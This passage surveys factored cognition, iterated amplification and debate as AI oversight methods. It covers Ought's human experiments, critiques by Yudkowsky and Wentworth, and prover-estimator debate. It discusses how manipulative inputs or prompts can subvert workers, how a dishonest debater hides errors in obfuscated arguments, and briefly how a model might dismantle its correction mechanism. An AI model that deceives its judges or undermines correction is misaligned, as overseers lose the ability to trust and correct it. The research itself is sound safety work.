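If a worker can receive only 100 million different inputs, you could record the response to each one and replace the worker with that table. A tree of such workers can do only what a tree of table lookups can do. Researchers could also write the table by hand, listing for each question which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The result would be a symbolic AI program with about four times as many entries as Cyc had in 2017. At Cyc's rate, writing it would take at least 4,000 person-years. The entries would describe how to reason and might cover more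 than Cyc's facts did, but nobody knows what they should contain.

This would defeat one of the main purposes of using people. Stuhlmüller hoped that researchers would not have to settle how an agent should make decisions or learn human values, because a system that imitated people's reasoning would inherit their uncertainty about these questions and could work on them later. That is plausible for a worker with ordinary understanding, who can notice that a question is strange or contains a typo and respond sensibly. But a table contains only what the people who wrote it anticipated, so if the workers are close to being a table, researchers have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

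As a compromise, researchers write a manual on how to split questions and train people to follow it. A worker with the manual is a compressed version of a table too big to write, much like a trained translator, who can translate any ten-word English sentence that makes sense. Nobody could list all those translations, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. The worker can still correct a misspelled word, although most of the expertise comes from the manual.

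Workers may need some kind of manual even if they see a lot. Suppose a worker has to decide what action a user would want, and asks "What are the user's values?" and then "What action is best according to these values?" Both questions seem sensible, but together they produce an action that pursues an imperfect estimate of the user's values as effectively as possible, which could be disastrous. A worker with good intentions and common sense might still not see the danger.

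### Protecting the worker from the question

Ought gave two reasons for keeping questions and replies short. Short messages are easier to automate, and they may make the system more secure. Some inputs, such as blackmail or a clever argument for sabotaging the group, might cause a well-meaning person to behave badly. Reliability amplification doesn't help, because ten copies of the same person who read the same argument will probably all fall for it.

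Christiano hoped that no one would have to read the whole argument. In one of his examples, a worker fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the words are behind separate pointers, workers can build a representation of the sentence's meaning without anyone reading the phrase. An attacker then has to manipulate the workers into producing the phrase themselves, which should be harder, especially if the workers word their messages somewhat randomly.

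Short inputs also make testing possible. Someone who writes a test question every 30 seconds can write about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people can write two million. Christiano suspected that deliberately looking for weaknesses would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions. At that rate, a small team could cover 100 million possible inputs, but no one could cover 10³⁰.

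The protection may not extend to the tree as a whole. Workers with pointers can run any program, so they could run a harmful one hidden in the input while each sees only an innocent-looking step. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly couldn't provide this security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Tiny inputs would therefore almost certainly limit workers' understanding in return for an uncertain benefit. That loss would be worth accepting only if a fairly small set of responses were enough for general reasoning. Christiano thought that if amplification worked at all, it had about a 50 per cent chance of using such a set in a form people understood, and a 50 per cent chance of using a messier one learned from people.

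You could also use high-bandwidth workers to find the core. A tree of 10²⁰ calls might be almost certain to run into a harmful input, while one of 10¹⁵ might avoid it and still design a good low-bandwidth worker. But if the smaller tree were corrupted, its design could contain the same harmful input and corrupt whoever checked it. Stuhlmüller expected the best bandwidth to be at least slightly higher than in Ought's examples, and said the choice would have to be informed by experiments with people.

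### Workers that have read the textbook

In notes he added later, Stuhlmüller mentioned in parentheses that the model could first be trained on a different problem, such as predicting natural language. This initial training has since changed the comparison with symbolic AI more than anything else in the plan. A language model trained to predict enormous amounts of text can usually tell whether "it" means the sofa or the door, though nobody wrote a rule about either. It can also translate languages its overseer doesn't know. Feigenbaum's bottleneck, getting knowledge out of experts and into a program, has largely disappeared for anything people have written about at length. These gains came from training a general method on more data with more computation, as Sutton would have predicted, rather than from decomposition or the distillation of large trees.

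The argument about lookup tables is also much weaker now, because a language model can read long inputs and apply ordinary understanding to them. Questions no longer have to be short for a worker to be easy to automate. The security problem remains, because people keep finding prompts that make language models ignore their instructions, and a prompt that works on one copy will usually work on the others.

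A model trained on algebra textbooks can prove the claim about prime groups without help, so the exercise no longer tests whether short-lived workers can learn a subject together. To test that, you would need concepts that weren't in the training data, so that the workers would again have to build up their understanding in notes and pointers.

Skills that no one has spelled out now limit performance less than they once did, but they make supervision harder. A model can learn to translate without anyone explaining how, but the ability is spread across billions of numbers. When Cyc reached a false conclusion, a person could in principle find the assertion responsible. With a tree of language models, a person can read the questions and answers the models exchange, but not the knowledge each model used.

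Scientific American reports a strong push among computer scientists to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. A tree of language models already combines the two, since its questions, budgets and message-passing rules are explicit and its workers learned from data. It also keeps two of symbolic AI's old difficulties. Each extra level multiplies the number of calls, so somebody has to pay for them or train a model to replace them. And although a model has read many examples of how people split problems, it can still choose sub-questions that conflict or leave out what matters, just as a person can.

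## What happened when people tried it, 2018 to 2020

Ought wanted models to do the small tasks eventually, but in 2018 no model could reason well enough about open-ended questions, so its first workers were people. Researchers were already writing programs that hired people, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small paid tasks.

Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, describes a toolkit that lets a program hire a worker by calling a function, much as Ought's algorithms would later call H. One program hired some workers to guess the words in a passage of almost illegible handwriting and others to vote on the guesses. It got 90 per cent of the words right.

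Little also compared workers who built on one another's results with workers who started afresh. When six people in turn improved a description of an image, the result scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 when six people wrote independently and voters picked a winner. When workers invented company names, seeing earlier suggestions raised the average rating but reduced the variety, so independent workers seemed more likely to produce an outstanding name. When workers deciphered blurred text, those working in turn were sometimes reluctant to change a wrong guess. These workers could see the whole image or passage, so the experiments tested collaboration more than isolation. Little thought that similar programs might one day write prose or code as well as an expert working alone, but he didn't attempt this.

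### Predicting slow judgements

One early project tested part of the plan without splitting any questions. A distilled model has to predict what people would conclude after careful thought, and those conclusions take a long time to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether quick judgements could replace most of the slow ones in the training data. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this to the first round of distillation, when the tree is still weak.

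Volunteers estimated the probability that a statement was true, and could revise their estimate twice. Some statements required a rough calculation, such as the claim that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. For these, people had 15 seconds for their first estimate, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third, and weren't allowed to look anything up. For statements from American politicians, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web. The project collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

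Evans and colleagues then hid many of the slow judgements and had algorithms predict them. On the calculation questions, one of the best algorithms had a mean squared error of 0.098 when trained on all the slow judgements outside the test set. When they hid 97 per cent of those training judgements, the error rose only to 0.114. Predicting 50 per cent every time gave an error of 0.138.

This is weaker evidence for distillation than it seems, because people's quick and slow judgements were more alike than the researchers had hoped, which made the substitution easy. The algorithm also ignored the question's text and relied on other people's responses to the same question, so it had no basis for answering new questions, which a distilled model has to do. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but found it hard to train them on fewer than 2,500 questions per task without overfitting.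 They concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

### Reading comprehension in 90-second pieces

To experiment with trees, Ought built Patchwork, a command-line tool, and then Mosaic, a web app that let several people work on the same tree. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

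Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took groups at least one to two hours this way, which is at least six times as long, so the groups solved only a few of those they attempted. Ought (2018) found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. People also needed shared conventions, for example about whether to hand back time they couldn't use well.

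To save time, Ought introduced oracles, participants who had all the background information and answered some of the sub-questions directly. Oracles took the sub-questions where decomposition seemed sure to work, and the other participants worked on the doubtful ones. This concentrated effort where it was most informative, but it relied on Ought correctly judging where decomposition would work.

Stuhlmüller was hesitant to draw conclusions, but said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem. He also acknowledged on LessWrong that Ought had so far run small experiments with people who knew the research background.

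Derek Elkins built another prototype, Affable, which stores and reuses people's actions. After he worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could evaluate every other expression without him. Ought then had a question-answering system that could run any program, but this universality was little help to its participants, who still had to work out how to answer questions about a page of English.

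### Relay programming

From September to November 2018, Ought also tested the sequential arrangement, in which each worker leaves notes for the next. The test was a game that Buck Shlegeris had suggested and Ben Goldhaber ran. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. A typical puzzle is to find how many ways you can write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

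The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which Project Euler could check automatically. In the example, the first player might usefully work out by hand that there are six ways to write 5, so that later players can test their code against that result.

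In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

The success rate was very low, but 48 hours divided among 40 puzzles is only 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. Many puzzles therefore got no more time than a single person would have needed, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, though they hadn't compared the two rigorously.

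Some chains worked well. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another puzzle, A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts produced an answer that counted as a failure because it was off by about one hundred-millionth.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours looking for numbers that contain every digit and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their code recorded which digits had appeared, but one line failed to mark the first digit as present, and the bug was still there when the chain ended. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which took longer than the ten minutes each player had.

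Reading often slowed players the most. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players gradually learned to help their successors by crossing out dead ends, labelling their notes, writing tests for parts of the program, and sometimes spending a whole turn tidying the document.

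Ought noticed that players needed several turns to learn to prepare the next person's work instead of racing to solve the puzzle, and most took only a few. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it was hard to tell whether a failure came from the relay or from the mathematics. Everyone could also read the original puzzle and all the notes, so the game tested short turns but not whether people can contribute without knowing the larger problem.

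### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought stopped having participants build answers from sub-answers and had them decide which of two existing answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this factored evaluation. Building answers had required extremely large trees for any interesting task, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing their abilities through decomposition. Choosing the better answer also gives a model something to optimise, whereas a demonstration doesn't show how bad each departure from it would be.

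Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses the example of laser eye surgery. One expert says the risks outweigh the benefits, and another says the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. You don't know enough to choose between them. But if two experts list the factors mentioned in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, you can read the posts and reward the more accurate list. You can do the same for a recent clinical trial. These lists help you judge which factors matter, then how surgery and glasses compare on them, and finally which original answer to accept.

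Ought tested this with the honest and malicious experts that Christiano had described. In one version, the experts read a review of a music album and gave conflicting accounts of the critic's opinion. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge. The experts could mislead in any way except by misquoting the review.

By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were specific to the rules of the game or to this kind of review. Some were more general, such as splitting each answer into separate claims and demanding evidence for each, or asking the experts which procedure the judge should follow. Ought thought none of these was enough on its own, and decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on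 strategy.

The trees became too large again. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for over two months, and the top judge still could not choose an answer. Ought then let the two experts pick one branch to dispute and concede the rest to each other. Debate saves work in the same way, because the judge follows only one line of argument. Ought also decided to test the method in smaller parts, starting with single-layer trees.

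### Movie reviews, one step at a time

Ought reported the main experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using several subclaims supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

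Each judge was supposed to see only part of the argument. Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Each judge read a few hundred characters, while a review might have 5,000. At least four people judged each step.

If the judges rejected any step, the method rejected the whole claim. Ought had to choose how much weight to give the more sceptical judges and how likely the judges had to think a step was true for it to pass. It chose settings that let through as many true claims as possible while keeping at least four-fifths of the accepted claims true. For comparison, other participants judged claims on their own, or claims with supporting quotations but no subclaims.

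| Form of the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, about four steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped, since people who saw only the claims couldn't tell which were true. When they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. Splitting the argument further added almost nothing. Ought reported no significant difference between the last two rows, and judges in the last row sometimes had more text to read.

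The figures also depend heavily on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. In the last row, a step failed if roughly the lowest probability any judge gave it was below 23 per cent. When a step instead passed only if the 25th percentile of the judges' probabilities was above 50 per cent, the method got fewer than 60 per cent of the claims right, compared with 51 per cent for always answering "false". Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe claims, even false ones.

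Ought examined the mistakes at this second setting, where judges had accepted nine false claims. One was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, including a mention that one of them had graduated from college, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

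In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a Chinese ban. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. Judges overlooked this, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. In eight of the nine cases, judges didn't notice that some important evidence was missing.

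Judges also rejected twelve true claims. In eight cases, mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review had a paragraph about the daily humiliations of a film's main character that made the film sound good as a whole, although no single sentence did.

Ought proposed better checks on the claims, rebuttals that could explain as well as quote, and larger trees with simpler steps. If rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument, larger trees give judges more chances to reject a sound argument by mistake. If judges accept a sound step 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, they accept a sound four-step argument 41 per cent of the time, close to what happened here, and a sound 20-step argument about 1 per cent of the time. To accept 80 per cent of sound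 200-step arguments, they would have to accept about 99.9 per cent of sound steps. Simpler steps would have to make judges much more reliable, or the method would have to combine their verdicts in a way that tolerates some mistakes.

Ought itself listed other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and it had told them to choose claims that suited this form of argument. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought discarded judgements when people said this had influenced them.

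### A failed idea or a small test?

These results can be read as evidence against decomposition, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth later read Ought's that way. The SAT questions were easy for one person but slow for a group that had to split them. Some of the movie-review errors also came directly from the isolation. Even with more training, a judge couldn't have known that one of the "brats" had graduated from college, because the judge couldn't see that part of the review.

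The opposite reading is that trees this small, with workers this inexperienced, provide little evidence about very large ones. The thought experiment with two levels of 100 assistants would take about 2,500 hours of work, and the entire relay experiment took about 2 per cent of that. None of the movie-review arguments had more than five steps. Most relay players were just beginning to learn how to leave useful notes, and nobody had a manual for splitting questions.

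The second reading is right that the experiments were small, but if only trees with millions of workers count, no experiment with people could count against the idea. Ought itself expected measurable progress at small sizes, and said that an argument five levels deep should reliably settle more claims than one with two levels.

A good test would therefore have compared trees of several depths, with the text per judge and the total number of judgements held constant and the settings fixed beforehand. Steady improvement with depth would have given some reason to expect further gains from larger trees. If results had not improved and the remaining errors had still come from missing context, that would have been serious evidence against larger trees.

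Measuring how the overhead changes with difficulty would also have helped. Suppose a question that takes one person ten minutes takes a group two hours, or 12 times as long. At the same ratio, a 100-minute question would take the group 20 hours, which is a long time but might be acceptable for producing training data. If the ratio also grew 12-fold, to 144, the harder question would take 240 hours. Ought's sessions give a rough figure for only one kind of question, so they don't show which of these is closer to the truth. For the relay, a useful test would have compared a practised team with the same people working alone for the same total time.

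The results count against the hope that people will find good decompositions easily or without much practice, but they are weak evidence about what a practised group could do. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, writing on LessWrong as jungofthewon, thought people could endlessly find real-world examples for and against factorisation. She was more interested in how researchers should change their views in response to results, and asked what preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) would look like in alignment research.

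### Why Ought turned to language-model tools

Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, a tool for making forecasts. At first, users did most of the work, including turning their beliefs into probabilities and tracking how these changed, but Ought planned to automate more of the reasoning over time. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still describes factored cognition as "unproven", and presents forecasting as a way to test delegating thought to machines.

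Language models had also become more useful for this work. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions such as which role the actress who played a certain character had in *Finding Nemo*. The system looked up the smaller questions on Google and answered about 30 per cent of the original questions correctly. On estimation questions, the model chose the same split as a person only 15 per cent of the time. To estimate how many cells a tiny frog has, for example, a person would divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought considered these results weak but promising evidence. By December 2020, according to jungofthewon's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Ought was adding features based on the much larger GPT-3 to help forecasters with the early stages of their work.

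In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought gave another reason for building a product. It had found choosing a task for the human experiments about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test. The task could have been essays, SAT questions, movie reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether it should have tested the mechanism on a simpler task. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. A product provided a definite task and users who cared about the answers, although the work most useful to them sometimes taught Ought nothing new about alignment. Even in 2022, Ought considered models barely capable enough to replace crowd workers.

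## Whether hard thinking can be cut into small pieces

Ought's experiments with people were too small to show whether hard problems can be split well, so critics and defenders have mostly argued from comparisons with companies, software and mathematics. The most precise results come from the theory of debate and concern the number of steps that somebody has to check.

### A group that knows more than its members

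Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote down his objections to iterated amplification in 2018, and MIRI published them with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky thought the plan had many adjustable parts, and that when Christiano changed one to address a difficulty, other difficulties got worse. He could find no version of the plan in which everything worked at once. For example, workers who read less are harder to manipulate but also understand less.

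The underlying question is whether many limited thinkers can together understand something that none of them understands alone. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Anyone who hopes a tree of 15-minute workers can produce new physics needs something like this reply, because no worker will ever learn the subject. But if the tree can have knowledge that no worker has, it might also pursue goals that none of them share, and the workers' good intentions would then be little guarantee of how the tree behaves.

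Yudkowsky argued that if you could check individual steps of thought for properties that add up to an intelligent and well-behaved whole, you would already have solved the alignment problem and could use the same knowledge to build a safe AI directly. Christiano agreed that this would solve the alignment problem, but not that you could then build the AI directly, because you might recognise safe steps without knowing which steps are effective, and an AI built that way could be very inefficient. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread his proposal on this point. But he called it "tricky" to combine agents into a stronger one without introducing new harmful aims, and could see why someone might think this was the whole problem.

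Yudkowsky also doubted the training, because he expected a model that imitates people to depart from them on unusual inputs. Christiano replied that you can retrain the model as new kinds of input appear. He thought the hard case was a rare error that can't be undone, such as a model dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. A reader of their exchange added that the argument for trusting each new model requires a person with assistants to detect harmful tendencies in it, which they may be unable to do even if they never do anything harmful themselves.

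### The comparison with bureaucracy

In 2022 John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided rant against splitting problems as an approach to alignment. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than a real one. Its defenders say that everyone in HCH is trying to help. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are too, but their organisations still lack coordination and clean boundaries between people's work.

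Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, listed several differences between copies of a model and a human organisation. The copies would have less office politics. An elaborate procedure for cooperating can be taught to one model, whereas an organisation has to train every employee. And if each agent asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), which could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth accepted the point about training, but said that proposals should then make the procedure central and test it on people. The point about size did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

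Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth relied too heavily on human institutions. Economic theories of why firms and markets waste resources assume that people want different things, and most of the waste disappears if everyone wants the same things. Wentworth replied that people with identical aims still have to find out how much each thing is worth and to whom. A commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents trusted one another, but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. They got rid of most of the negotiation by agreeing that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid.

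Wei Dai answered that such extra work needn't matter much to HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour. This is a good defence of the idealised tree, but it doesn't apply to a real one, where labour costs money.

Wentworth also worried that persuasive messages would spread up the tree whether or not they were true. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each worker above will pass it on. If one call in a million produces such a reply, a tree of a billion calls contains a thousand of them, and the most persuasive ones get furthest. When a commenter asked whether it would help if the workers could run experiments, Wentworth said that would make him a lot more optimistic.

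### Problems that resist splitting

Wentworth accepted that many problems split well, giving production lines and competitive markets as examples, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a plan to solve alignment by decomposition has to split a great many subproblems, and he thought a single one that people can't split would ruin the plan. If 99 per cent of subproblems split well and a plan needs 1,000 of them, chosen independently, the chance that all 1,000 split well is about 1 in 23,000.

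The objection is weaker if a single worker can solve a piece that is hard to split. Christiano and colleagues wanted each decomposition to improve on what one copy of the model can do, so the pieces can get larger as the model gets better. A different plan may also avoid the difficult piece, just as Slagle's integration program could try another substitution. The objection therefore applies to subproblems that no single worker can solve and no plan can avoid, and nobody knows whether alignment contains any.

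Wentworth thought business already shows how badly people split such work. A company's owner knows what they want from a contract but doesn't know the law, and their lawyer has the opposite problem. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two could together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to close this gap.

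He was responding to Ajeya Cotra's proposal for "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get expert-quality work from a model that has the relevant knowledge. One commenter objected that sandwiching can test any method of supervision and doesn't require anyone to split a problem. Another blamed the lawyer's difficulties on how little information can pass between two human brains. That may be right, but even less can pass between workers who exchange short texts and then forget them.

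A commenter with experience of engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but that they have to explain things to each other constantly, until everyone understands much of the whole. They need this understanding because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm, or to realise that the customer's requirements aren't quite what everyone thought. He was sure that a project would collapse if you replaced the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

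Splitting work among more people can steeply increase the total time it takes. As an invented example, suppose a project contains 100 hours of productive work, and each new worker first needs 12 minutes to understand the task and the notes.

| Length of a turn | Productive minutes per turn | Turns needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 108 | 56 | 112 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 334 | 167 hours |
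| 15 minutes | 3 | 2,000 | 500 hours |
| 12 minutes | 0 | no number is enough | never finishes |

Before anyone had played Ought's relay game, Shah predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 person-hours in ten-minute turns, over 50 times as long as he would need alone. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible. In 2022 he added that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even for somewhat harder problems. The alternative to longer turns is choosing pieces that take less time to understand.

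### What a good piece hides

Rafael Harth proposed distinguishing between solving a subproblem and merely making progress by the length of the solution, counting only the information that the rest of the problem needs. If you think about a chess position for an hour, you may learn dozens of things about possible moves, and there is probably no short way to pass them all on. But if you ask how good one particular bishop move is, the whole answer may be that it is terrible, and you don't need to know why. In Harth's account, a good decomposition hides as much complexity as possible behind such short answers.

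He illustrated this with a program of 900,000 lines. An amateur who writes 50 lines an hour would need 18,000 hours, so 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. Harth guessed that this estimate was too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line gets harder to write as the program grows.

Now suppose the program divides into three parts of 300,000 lines, joined by simple interfaces, which are descriptions of what each part can expect from the others. Each team needs to understand only its own part and two short descriptions, so the whole program takes little more work than three separate programs of 300,000 lines. If the work of writing an undivided program grew with the square of its length, this division would save two-thirds of it, minus the work added by the interfaces. Harth acknowledged that real programs rarely divide so neatly, and that finding the division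 is part of the work.

One objection is that total work is a better measure than the length of the answers. If a worker has to find out whether a program contains any errors and passes the whole question to somebody else, the answer is a single word, but delegating it saves no work. Total work includes finding the split, explaining each piece to someone new, solving the pieces and combining the results. Harth's measure leaves out most of this. But it does identify a firm limit for factored cognition, because a worker with a small workspace can't use a long answer, however little work it took to produce.

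A commenter on Harth's post doubted that short reports would be enough, because understanding seemed to him more like a crowd of specialists all listening at once and speaking up when something relevant arises. Programmers can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because they remember exceptions when they matter, for instance when the code contains a file path. Similarly, someone in a meeting may say nothing until a colleague suggests an idea that person tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he wrote, you present your report and leave, so you aren't there when your knowledge would matter. Harth had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, but didn't think it made the problem unsolvable.

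Asking about every possible exception at every step might fix this, but a plan with 50 steps and 200 kinds of possible trouble would need 10,000 questions, most of them pointless, and somebody would first have to think of the 200 kinds. This resembles Dennett's version of the frame problem. A worker who already knows a lot can notice many exceptions in one reading, but only those that show up in their own workspace. To notice that two steps conflict, as the subgoals did in the blocks problem, someone has to see both.

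### An error nobody can locate

Short answers and clear steps can still produce an argument that no one can check. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human judges and debaters. They had found remedies for some simpler tricks, such as cross-examination, which could prevent a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous term and deciding later what it meant. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

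Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the problem using an example about prime numbers that they credit to Barnes. A small case shows how it works. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a divisor between 2 and 89, since its square root is just under 90. The debater splits the claim into four:

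1. 8,051 has no divisor from 2 to 23.
2. It has none from 24 to 45.
3. It has none from 46 to 67.
4. It has none from 68 to 89.

The split is valid, because 8,051 must be prime if all four claims are true. But the fourth claim is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97. An honest opponent can win by finding the factor 83.

If we replace 8,051 with a roughly 600-digit product of two secret primes, a quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method on an ordinary computer can find its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters know that one of the claims must be false, but neither knows which, so the honest debater can only guess. If the dishonest one splits the range into ten intervals and keeps splitting the chosen interval into ten, reaching single numbers takes about 300 levels. The chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Being certain of finding the error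 would require searching essentially the whole tree.

The honest debater can't win by saying there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. The judge could run the quick test in this example, but most questions don't have one.

The difficulty doesn't depend on large numbers. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them essential, and one is false. To someone who can't tell the steps apart, each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. It's reasonable to believe any one step, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the argument. In a tree of workers, 1,000 people could each report that their step is almost certainly right without anyone making an obvious mistake. Barnes and Christiano believed the problem might seriously limit both iterated amplification and debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose in the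 earlier experiments without anyone designing them in advance.

### A critic who gives probabilities

One solution is to make the debaters write out every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2024 that an honest debater can then win efficiently. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument, and recursive debate was attractive because nobody had to write out more than one branch.

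Prover-estimator debate keeps the branching and gives the critic an easier job. It works like this:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for the claim.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
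4. Alice chooses one of the sub-claims, and they repeat the process with that one.
5. At the bottom, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

With the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a divisor and give each a 10 per cent chance, without having to find the divisor. These estimates are consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice can pick an interval and say that Bob has underestimated the chance that it has no divisor. If a person could check the interval immediately, she would usually gain 0.1 points, but one time in ten she would lose 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. To do better, she would need to know where the divisor is.

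Bob can misuse this freedom against an honest opponent. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 essential steps, all of them true. Bob claims that exactly one is false, without saying which. He gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent and her conclusion a probability of zero. Alice knows he is wrong, but he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on any single step, so she can't gain much by correcting him.

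To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that Alice can find a split that is stable. A split is ρ-stable if it meets the following condition for every ε. Whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all of q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q. If it needs only a majority, and two-thirds of the sub-claims are true, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the true ones would have to fail to overturn the majority. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and they appear as authors on the revision of July 2026.)

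Under this condition, if Alice can answer every sub-question, being honest earns her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is only 1/4,096, but the theorem also limits what Alice can earn by lying. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who keeps her average reward low if she often answers incorrectly. This holds even if she uses unstable splits and sub-questions that neither of them can answer. The method will therefore reject some true conclusions when the arguments for them are unstable, but this instability doesn't make it accept false ones.

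The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), so Alice can't use many sub-claims at once. With ten, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so Alice might still succeed with a false answer to a particular one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, and training would have to find him without them. One reader admired the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. That seems fair, since an honest prover who has only a fragile argument still loses.

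### How many checks are enough?

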